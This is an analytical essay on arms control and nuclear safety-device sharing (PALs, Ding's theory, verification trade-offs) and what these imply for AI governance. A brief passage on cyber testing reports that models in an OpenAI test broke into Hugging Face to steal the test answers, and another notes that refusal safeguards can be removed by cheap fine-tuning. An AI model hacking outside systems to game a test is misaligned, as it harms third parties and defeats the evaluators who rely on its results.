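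Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, partly worked around the moratorium. An official summary, *Hydronuclear experiments*, describes tests in which the nuclear material either failed to sustain a chain reaction or barely did so. Some released a negligible amount of nuclear energy. The experiments helped to identify one-point safety problems in several weapons of the time, but some of the necessary design changes had to wait until full testing resumed.

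Finding the faults was therefore easier to separate from weapon testing than repairing them was. A designer could learn from a tiny release of energy that a weapon was unsafe, but might need a full explosion to learn whether a safer version still worked. The small experiments also taught designers how their weapons behaved, and to an outsider, a very small safety experiment and a very small weapon test may look the same.

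That ambiguity still causes disagreement. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings December 2025* (2025) reports that Admiral Richard Correll told Congress in October 2025 that neither China nor Russia had conducted a nuclear explosive test. But the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee cited an agency assessment that both countries had carried out tests beyond the American "zero-yield" standard, which allows no self-sustaining chain reaction.

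### Would a test ban make weapons less safe?

For decades, American officials cited safety as a reason not to ban nuclear tests. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress that some US weapons had safety problems. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* later cited the panel as proof that tests were necessary, and argued that President Clinton's plan for a ban amounted to unilateral disarmament. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had made a similar argument for testing existing weapons and new safety features.

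Critics suspected that safety was partly a respectable label for other work. A 1992 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times pointed to Cheney's own annual report, which described two tests planned for that year. Both were meant to improve how American weapons would perform in a nuclear war, and neither concerned safety or reliability. The writer added that the military had handled more than 60,000 nuclear weapons over 46 years, through crashes, fires and drops, without one accidental nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring but weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a very unsafe design might go many years without the kind of accident that would set it off.

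Congress tried to separate the two kinds of testing by law. A 1992 law halted tests temporarily and allowed up to 15 after that, mainly for safety improvements, before the end of September 1996 (*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Arms Control Today, 2019). Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and never used the allowance. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since September 1992.

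The prediction of disarmament was wrong. More than 30 years later, the United States still has a large arsenal, which it maintains with computer simulations, inspections and experiments that produce no chain reaction. Retiring older weapons was also a cheaper way to make the arsenal safer. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by critics of the weapons laboratories, attributed much of the progress on the Drell panel's concerns to these retirements.

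The test ban probably did leave US warheads less safe than they could have been, as advocates of testing argued, but the loss was far smaller than they claimed. The warheads on American submarines still use a type of explosive that is easier to set off by accident than the one in many other US weapons. Replacing it would have been easier if designers could have tested new versions of the warheads. The ban also stopped much testing that had no safety purpose.

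### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was hard to verify. Both sides said they were keeping to its 150-kiloton limit, but by the 1980s there were about 160 claims of cheating on file in Geneva. The Soviet Union preferred to check by measuring ground shaking from a distance, while the United States wanted its experts to lay cables close to each Soviet explosion. Don Eilers, who helped develop the cable method at Los Alamos, recalls in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996) that for a year and a half the delegations mostly looked at each other across the table.

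In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try the measurement methods on real explosions, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Teams from both countries measured the Kearsarge explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Shagan explosion in Soviet Kazakhstan that September. Kearsarge cost $25 million and its only purpose was to test the measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

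The cable method measures a bomb's yield, the energy it releases, from outside the bomb. Under rules that the two sides later added to the treaty, the host drills a second hole, usually about 11 metres from the one that holds the weapon. The visitors install up to six sensing cables in it while the host watches. When the bomb explodes, instruments record how fast the shock wave moves through the rock and along the cables. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists who know the rock's properties can calculate the yield. The visitors also explain their recording format and software so that the host can read the data.

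With fast enough instruments, a cable so close to a bomb could reveal how the weapon worked as well as its yield, so the agreement limited the instruments each side could use. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, nevertheless shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details. Eilers thought he did it to show off Soviet technology, since the Americans had nothing as good.

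The two sides then designed equipment together to keep secrets off the cables. Files listed by the National Archives show that they were already evaluating an "anti-intrusion device" in 1988. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days on the details of such equipment in October 1990. Joint design made sense because each side was both host and visitor, so it needed a device that protected its own secrets but still let it measure the other side's yield.

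The measurements agreed well, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible in 1990. The experiment succeeded partly because the treaty required only one number, the explosion's yield. Neither side had to open a bomb or explain its design, and knowing that an explosion was below 150 kilotons would not help anyone copy the bomb. The two sides also had similar technical abilities, and relations between their leaders were improving.

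The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on verification while still disagreeing about testing. On the day of Kearsarge, the White House praised the experiment but insisted that the United States must keep testing for the safety and effectiveness of its weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). The cable method was little used afterward. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990, and the new rules applied to only three American tests before the United States stopped testing too.

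The contacts lasted longer, and some already existed through published science. Los Alamos had copied a Soviet generator for very strong magnetic fields from descriptions in journals, and the copy performed better in one respect and worse in another. After the Soviet collapse, weapon scientists from both countries began joint experiments and then worked together to protect Russian nuclear material from theft. Los Alamos Science reports that by 1996 spending on the laboratories' joint protection programme had grown from $2 million to $45 million, and the number of participating Russian institutes from one to eight.

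## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with rivals

Test-ban monitors could measure an explosion from a nearby hole without looking inside the bomb. Devices that prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations are harder to share, because designers attach them to the weapon or build them into it. The United States has considered sharing such devices with rivals several times, and it helped Moscow twice but refused China and Pakistan.

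### Locks and sensors

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, mentions what insiders call the "always/never rule", which requires that a nuclear weapon always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise.

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Engineers later placed the locks deep inside the weapon and designed them to disable it after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass them.

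An environmental sensing device checks that the weapon is on its way to a target. In normal flight, a missile warhead undergoes strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it re-enters the atmosphere. Accelerometers and other instruments detect this sequence, and the warhead will not arm without it. A warhead that falls off a lorry, or that a thief takes without its missile, does not go through the sequence.

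Modern American weapons also have two switches called stronglinks, which keep stray electricity away from the parts that start the explosion. One lets current through only when it receives a signal that a person enters, and the other only when it receives a signal that matches the right flight path. Suppose each would wrongly let current through in one accident out of 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which is the most the Department of Defense allows. This calculation doesn't hold if a single fire can destroy both switches. Designers therefore add weaklinks, which are parts that the weapon needs to work and that fail before the stronglinks do.

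These features can make a weapon heavier or bulkier, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that designers trade safety against performance. Some American warheads lack one or more of them.

The United States developed PALs largely because it had placed nuclear weapons with its allies. Around 1960, American inspectors at a European airfield found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was a young sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist among the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted PALs to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, covered every American nuclear weapon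 assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

### Ding's argument

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four American decisions about sharing nuclear weapon safety devices. He argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how well the two sides' specialists know each other.

A country can share a simple safety device by describing the concept. Once competent engineers hear that a coded lock can interrupt a weapon's arming circuit, they can design their own without seeing an American one.

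Complex devices require tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. An engineer can write that a lock should be hard to bypass, but judging whether a particular lock in a particular warhead meets that standard takes experience with both. Complex devices also tend to be highly integrated, meaning they are built closely into the system they protect. An American expert could not explain one without explaining part of an American warhead, and could give little useful advice without learning about the other country's warhead.

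The United States may worry that a rival it helps will learn to defeat American locks or pick up ideas for better weapons. The rival may worry about a hidden "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn off its arsenal in a war. That suspicion is reasonable, since an advanced permissive action link (PAL) can already disable a weapon, and the recipient would have to be certain that nobody else could trigger it. Ding concludes that rivals will share complex devices only when regular technical contact has built enough trust between their specialists.

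| Recipient | Period | Technology at issue | Technical contact, on Ding's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic PAL concepts | Not needed | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Too little | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Too little | Withheld, but Pakistan got basic security aid |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex technology | Regular | Shared |

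### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech. The United States had barely begun fitting them to its own weapons. It had a selfish reason to tell the Soviet Union about them, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would probably have hit America or one of its allies.

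The disclosure did the United States little harm, because it revealed that American weapons had coded locks but not the codes or the circuits. The Soviet Union would have to build its own locks, so it didn't need to worry about an American kill switch. It later put locks on its weapons, but the American hint may not have made much difference, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep tight control of their officers.

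Accounts of this case differ in ways that matter for Ding's theory. RAND credits the success with Moscow to a history of engagement between the two sides, while Ding credits the simplicity of the idea. A note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, dates the sharing to the 1970s. By then the two governments had negotiated several arms control agreements, which would make RAND's explanation more plausible than in 1962, when they had much less contact to build on. The two dates may refer to different exchanges, and an idea disclosed in 1962 could have come up again in later talks.

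### China, 1990–99

American and Chinese nuclear scientists had met many times before 1990. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who knew many of the people involved, traces these contacts to the political opening of the early 1970s in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Between 1972 and 1977, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. In July 1978, 12 prominent Chinese scientists visited Los Alamos, mainly to discuss nuclear physics, fusion and lasers.

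Agnew, who by then ran Los Alamos, hosted them. At a Washington banquet the following January, a Chinese physicist introduced as K.C. Wang asked about his interests. Agnew said "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. He was then invited to China, and in 1980, having left Los Alamos to run a company, he gave a talk at Fudan University. When he was invited back, he agreed on condition that he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site, and on that trip he became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and took some rock home. American experts wanted the rock because the type of ground affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the earth. So the visit built goodwill and helped the United States monitor Chinese tests.

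None of this led to shared safety devices. The Clinton administration considered giving China PAL technology in the early 1990s but feared that it would reveal too much about American weapons, according to a New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007). From 1994 the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on less sensitive subjects, such as guarding and tracking nuclear material. That programme ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets.

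Hecker rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help. This is good evidence that China could build an arsenal alone. It is weaker evidence on whether the United States was right to withhold PALs, because a country that can design its own warheads can also learn a lot from seeing part of another country's.

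### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and its military seized power the next year. According to the report that Lewis quotes, the US government debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan after the tests and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Others feared that it would reveal too much about American weapons, and Pakistan suspected that the devices would contain a kill switch.

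The United States withheld the locks and instead gave Pakistan about $100 million worth of more basic security aid, including training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan could use all of this without showing anyone a warhead. For example, a guard can use night-vision goggles to protect a bunker without knowing how the weapon inside works, and Pakistan can't learn anything about American weapons from the goggles.

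Such aid protects weapons from outsiders much better than from an officer who is authorised to be in the bunker. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks designed in Pakistan, but outsiders can't check how good the locks are.

### Russia, 1994–2007

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with thousands of warheads, little money to guard them and weapon scientists who had lost much of their income. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which began in 1994, American and Russian specialists worked together to protect warheads and nuclear material from accident and theft. Ding treats this as the one case where the United States shared complex technology with a rival.

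Many of these specialists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and the research that followed. They had seen one another's instruments and learned which questions not to ask. That experience made the new exchange easier, but the two sides still agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques instead of specific weapon designs. So even in Ding's most successful case, specialists withheld part of the technology.

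### Could better locks make nuclear war more likely?

A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may take more risks with them. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, raising the overall danger.

Suppose a country keeps five weapons ready to fire, and each has a one in 10,000 chance a year of unauthorised use, so the total risk is about one in 2,000 a year. Good locks cut the chance for each weapon to one in 100,000, but the government then feels safe enough to keep 100 weapons ready. The total risk rises to about one in 1,000. Locks that make each weapon ten times safer reduce the total risk only if the number of ready weapons grows less than tenfold.

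These numbers are invented, but the United States did behave somewhat like this, because PALs made it acceptable to deploy more weapons. American commanders resisted PALs at first, but accepted them because locked weapons could be spread out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install PALs.

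Spreading weapons out can also make a war less likely, because a government that expects its weapons to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire at the first warning. Whether a lock helps therefore depends on what its owner would have done without it. If Pakistan was going to put its weapons on alert in the next crisis anyway, everyone was better off if those weapons had good locks. But if it was holding back only because it lacked locks, American help could have done harm.

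Another objection is that helping a new nuclear state rewards it for building the bomb. No government would build a bomb just to obtain PALs, but it might value the recognition that comes with official American help, and its neighbours might expect the same treatment. This is a serious problem for a formal agreement with one country, but publishing a basic concept avoids most of it, because everyone gets the same information and no country is singled out for recognition. Lewis mentions a 1999 article in which a friend argued, after Pakistan's coup, for declassifying basic information about PALs.

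China's later history is inconclusive. Hecker credits cooperation with helping China protect its nuclear materials better and become a more responsible nuclear power. Over the same decades, China moved towards matching the American and Russian arsenals. Nothing suggests that better-guarded material caused that growth, but safety cooperation didn't prevent it.

### Other explanations for the four decisions

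Law explains the Pakistani case fairly well. Pakistan is not one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so the treaty's ban on helping others to make weapons applied to it. Officials could argue about whether a lock such as a PAL counts as help, but the legal problem was real. China is one of the five and joined the treaty in 1992, so the ban did not prevent the United States from sharing PALs with it. American secrecy laws covered warhead information whichever country wanted it, but American leaders could usually find a legal way to share when they wanted to. They found ways to work with Russia and had earlier helped France with sensitive nuclear security matters.

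Domestic politics clearly helped to end the laboratory exchange with China in 1999. It explains less about the Soviet case, because American officials shared the idea at the end of 1962, one of the worst moments in the Cold War for doing Moscow a favour. This supports Ding's view that a simple idea is easy to share, because an official can put it in a speech without asking Congress for money or inviting Soviet engineers to a laboratory. In the 1990s, American politicians feared that Russian warheads would be stolen and were willing to pay to protect them. Politics and technical trust both favoured helping Russia, so nobody can tell from this case how much the scientists' friendships mattered.

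The strongest alternative to Ding's theory is that the outcomes depended on the recipient's posture, meaning how it deploys its weapons. Moscow kept many weapons ready to fire in both periods, so better control over them could only help. Experts believed that China and Pakistan stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles, and better locks might have encouraged them to put the two together. Posture would therefore explain all four outcomes without relying on complexity or trust. But RAND reports a worry about readiness only for Pakistan. For China, the newspaper account cites fear of revealing American technology, which fits Ding's argument better.

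Ding's theory depends on contact with China having been too weak to build the trust that weapon safety requires, but Hecker's history describes nearly 20 years of visits before 1990, some involving people from both weapons programmes. Ding could plausibly reply that talks about fusion and ancient swords don't build that kind of trust, and that Los Alamos kept its visitors away from classified work. But that reply makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always decide afterwards that the contact was of the wrong kind.

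In the Pakistani case, American specialists wanted to share, but lawyers and diplomats stopped them. A lack of trust among scientists therefore can't have been the main obstacle in Washington, although it may have been in Islamabad.

Four cases are too few to separate the possible explanations. The United States was the potential donor in all of them, and only one involved sharing complex technology. The devices also became more complex over time, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from the effects of other changes after the 1960s. A theory that Washington shares safety technology only with Moscow would also fit all four outcomes. Ding's claim about simple ideas is the better supported half of his argument, since it rests on an easily understood mechanism and a disclosure made in very bad political conditions. His claim that technical contact makes it possible to share complex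 technology depends heavily on Russia in the 1990s, when many other conditions were also unusual.

### A PAL for AI

Jason Matheny, who served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and later became head of RAND, is among those who have called for an equivalent of the PAL for AI. They hope to find a safeguard that a country would want even its rivals to have.

NSCAI recommended in 2021 that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on such safeguards for autonomous weapons. These safeguards might stop unauthorised people from using a weapon or changing the settings that control its behaviour. The commission thought the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", to prevent such weapons from spreading or getting out of control.

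The commission was unsure whether there is a true equivalent that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without greatly improving the weapon's military performance. The original PAL meets that standard only if performance is defined narrowly. The lock didn't make bombs more powerful, but it let the United States put them in places where it would otherwise have hesitated to leave them. RAND is similarly concerned that more controllable AI systems are more likely to end up in military and other critical uses, including some where they are still not reliable enough.

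If Ding is right, the easiest PAL for AI to share would be one simple enough to describe in a speech. One of the commission's proposals comes close. The commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their military systems, which would prevent automatic escalation in specific situations unless a person intervened. Each country could program its own version, so none would have to hand over code or run a rival's software that might contain something hidden.

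To make a tripwire work, engineers would need to know how the weapon recognises an attack, what its operators see and how the rest of the software might bypass the restriction. A rival who offered detailed help would learn much of this too. Proving to the other side that the tripwire works would raise the same difficulty, and NSCAI thought states were unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the code in their weapons. According to Ding, specialists would have to work together on easier problems before attempting that kind of cooperation.

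RAND recommends starting such contact early, even if the two sides discuss only AI governance and not technical details. The Chinese case gives some reason for caution, since years of visits on other subjects did not lead to shared weapon safety devices. Talks about AI governance may be worthwhile in themselves, but there is little evidence that they would prepare either side to exchange sensitive methods later.

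Official contacts can also be lost. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

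## Which features make a technology separable, and whether AI has them

Ding's theory concerns when one government will give another a safety device. More often, rivals try to limit a technology and check that the other side complies. Three theories from political science help explain why this worked for battleships and long-range missiles but failed for anti-satellite weapons. These theories are mainly about weapons, so they need some adapting to fit AI research.

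### When defence looks like attack

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. This problem, called the security dilemma, arises even among states that want peace. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid German trade and cut Germany off from its colonies.

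The dilemma is mildest when outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, get some warning if a neighbour starts preparing to attack, and agree to ban the weapons an attacker would need. Forts are the clearest example of a defensive weapon because they can't be used to invade another country.

Few cases are that clear. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only against planes that come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another. Jervis still thinks some weapons are plainly more useful for attack than for defense, or the reverse, so he considers it too pessimistic to say, as one Spanish diplomat did, that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

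It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis combines the two questions to describe four possible worlds. Alex Ray's forum post *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* adapts them to AI, replacing attack with capability and defence with safety.

| World | What has the advantage | Can outsiders tell the two apart? | Jervis's result for states | Ray's result for AI developers |
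|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack, or capability | No | Doubly dangerous | Doubly dangerous |
| 2 | Defence, or safety | No | A dilemma, but states can often be secure without threatening others | A dilemma, but developers may avoid conflict |
| 3 | Attack, or capability | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Warning signs can lead to negotiation |
| 4 | Defence, or safety | Yes | Doubly stable | Doubly stable |

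Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 was close to world 1 and that most of history has been closer to world 2. Ray places AI in world 1, because developers gain power by investing in capability and outsiders can't reliably see how they divide their effort. A developer can also win recruits and public support just by appearing to care about safety. But Ray calls the analogy weak and doubts that it offers much strategic insight.

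The analogy with Jervis's scheme for separating offense from defense is weak mainly because safety does not defend against capability as a fort defends against an army. A method that stops a model from deceiving its users protects people from that model, but not from a rival's stronger one. Security work fits the scheme better, since a patched server does resist an attacker.

Jervis's discussion of nuclear weapons may be more useful than the four worlds. When two states deter each other by threatening each other's cities, a system that protects one side's cities threatens the other, because the protected side could then attack without fearing retaliation. Similarly, a state might reasonably worry about a rival's very good method of controlling AI if that method let the rival trust AI with weapons.

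### What inspectors learn besides cheating

Even if outsiders can't judge a state's posture from a distance, the state can invite them in to look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude that states seldom do this, despite how much money they would save by arming less, because inspectors often see too much. For example, somebody who enters a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

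An agreement therefore has to let each side see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the side doing the looking would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model in which one state may arm secretly and the other watches. If the watcher has only spies and satellites, the agreement holds when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

This leaves out a discount for future gains. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the cheat gets *G* more than it would if the agreement collapsed. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*, and the cheat then loses *S*, the reward for keeping the agreement. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

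Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The right side is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and the left side is 1 + 9*τ*, so spies and satellites must catch at least one attempt in three. If they catch only one in five, the watcher will want inspectors. The agreement may then fail because of what else the inspectors would learn, even though the agreement would make both states better off.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses.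 The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

### Technologies in the dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked in 2023 which technologies make this trade-off worst. They looked at how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which they call "distinguishability", and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which they call "integration". Ding uses "integration" more narrowly, to mean how closely a device is built into a weapon.

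If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, verifying an arms control agreement requires more intrusive inspections. If the technology is widespread, each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They classified 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

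| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widespread is the technology? | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on both, including long-range missiles from 1970 |
| Yes | Widespread | 16 | Agreements on many, such as warships, with limited inspections or none |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on three, including nuclear technology |
| No | Widespread | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with serious verification problems |

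Long-range rockets became easier to separate into military and civilian uses over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

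Satellite technology, by contrast, was hard to separate into peaceful and hostile uses. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

These histories are good evidence because the same two rivals succeeded with one technology and failed with another. The table is weaker evidence, since Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves and only five fall in the dead zone. Diplomatic relations also changed over the period.

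They expect AI to be in the dead zone. An outsider can't easily tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, which could reveal a great deal about other weapons and products. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, disagree about the most dangerous case, a project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task). They think such a project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, so rivals could verify a ban on it.

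That would be plausible for a secret government project. But the leading companies now build their strongest models with the same staff and chips that they use for commercial products, so a rival would have trouble distinguishing a superintelligence project from product development. Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger for the very large data centres that such a project would probably need.

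### Counting computing power

AI as a whole may be in the dead zone even if some parts of it are not. For example, rivals might measure the computing power used in training. The total number of calculations is the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed it achieves, and the training time in seconds. If 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations per second ran at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they would do about 10²⁶ calculations.

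You can't tell what a model is for from the amount of training it took. A model that designs drugs might take as long to train as one that plans air strikes. But an agreement can limit the amount of training whatever its purpose, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Inspectors would then not need to judge intentions. The 1946 plan for atomic energy took the same approach.

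How much an inspection exposes depends on what the inspectors examine. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests auditing the main chip makers' production and sales, then comparing the totals with the chips that known projects declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check, and none of these methods would require anyone to see code.

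It is much harder to find out what the chips are being used for. A data centre might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and an inspector examining the work could see bank records, trade secrets or military plans. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in checks that could prove compliance without revealing everything else. Some doubt that such tools could yet withstand a government determined to fake its workloads.

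A cap on training compute would also leave some progress unrestricted. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of calculations, and developers increasingly improve models by using more computing power after training. A treaty could reasonably limit training compute, but negotiators would have to lower the limit over time.

### Sharing a way to train refusals

A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests is easy to share. It may fit in a paper and reveal nothing about the design of the donor's model or the donor country's networks. The recipient can test it on its own model, without inspectors or foreign code. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off hardly arises, because the donor doesn't need to check anything.

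If two sides promise to make their AI models refuse dangerous questions, each will find it hard to verify that the other has kept the promise. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot refuses such questions, but the developer may keep another copy that answers them, and outsiders would have to search its computers to be sure. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that people can remove such safeguards cheaply by training the model a little further on dangerous material.

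Some proposals would use refusals as arms control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states might train an autonomous drone to refuse to take part in attacks, and prove to others that they had. The drone's defensive posture would then be distinguishable from an offensive one, in Jervis's sense. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that methods such as RLHF sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and lists proving an AI system's properties to another country as an unsolved problem. The drone would also have to judge what counts as defence. According to Jervis, diplomats at the failed disarmament talks between the wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones.

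Refusal training is therefore easy to share separately from capabilities, but not yet easy to verify separately. It also isn't purely protective, since a government could use the same method to make a model refuse to criticise that government.

### Testing cyber ability

A test of a model's hacking ability does badly by the criteria of all three theories. Both defenders and attackers can use the ability. Rivals who wanted to confirm a score would need access to the model or the test questions, and either could help them attack. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone because nearly every army and business depends on the same software.

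A recent accident shows how hard it can be to tell a test from an attack. Fortune (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. By then Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might well have taken the test for an American attack.

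Rivals could still share general advice on testing, such as how many attempts to allow or how to tell whether a model has seen the questions before. Sharing this advice would reveal much less than jointly testing real systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* likewise finds that the risk depends on the area of cooperation.

### How different is AI from nuclear technology?

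Many people who want international rules for AI take nuclear agreements as their model, but critics say the technologies are too different. According to Klyman and Piliero, a sharp line separates civilian from military nuclear programmes, and AI has no such line. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also calls AI "inseparable", whereas it classes nuclear technology as separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment.

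Nuclear technology was less separable than this suggests, as India's research reactor and Iran's enrichment plants showed. Vaynman and Volpe class it as a technology whose peaceful and military uses look alike. They think states accepted nuclear inspections because the technology is narrow. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks, banks or telephone networks.

The most important difference is therefore how widely people use AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every part of an economy. An inspector who could freely examine an AI company's systems might also learn about many of its customers.

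Software is also easy to copy. A government can count fuel rods, but it can't be sure that it has found every copy of a model, and nobody can recall a model that its developer has released. This is a strong argument against treaties that try to control who has existing models, but not against sharing safety methods, which take almost no effort to copy and do more good the more developers use them.

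Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A government would need domestic laws before it could promise anything on its companies' behalf, and the companies would want to protect their trade secrets. Chemical companies had the same concern when governments drew up the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They pressed for limits on inspections, but the treaty still included inspections.

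The 2025 AI Frontiers essay adds that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. It concludes that nuclear rules are a poor model for AI. Yet gradual gains could make an agreement easier to keep. In the earlier example, if the value of successful cheating fell from 50 to 20, the right side of the inequality would fall from 4 to 1, and the agreement would hold without monitoring. The result would change if the agreement also became less valuable, or if small violations added up. It would change much more if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive military advantage, because cheating would then be extremely tempting.

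### Are chips the new uranium?

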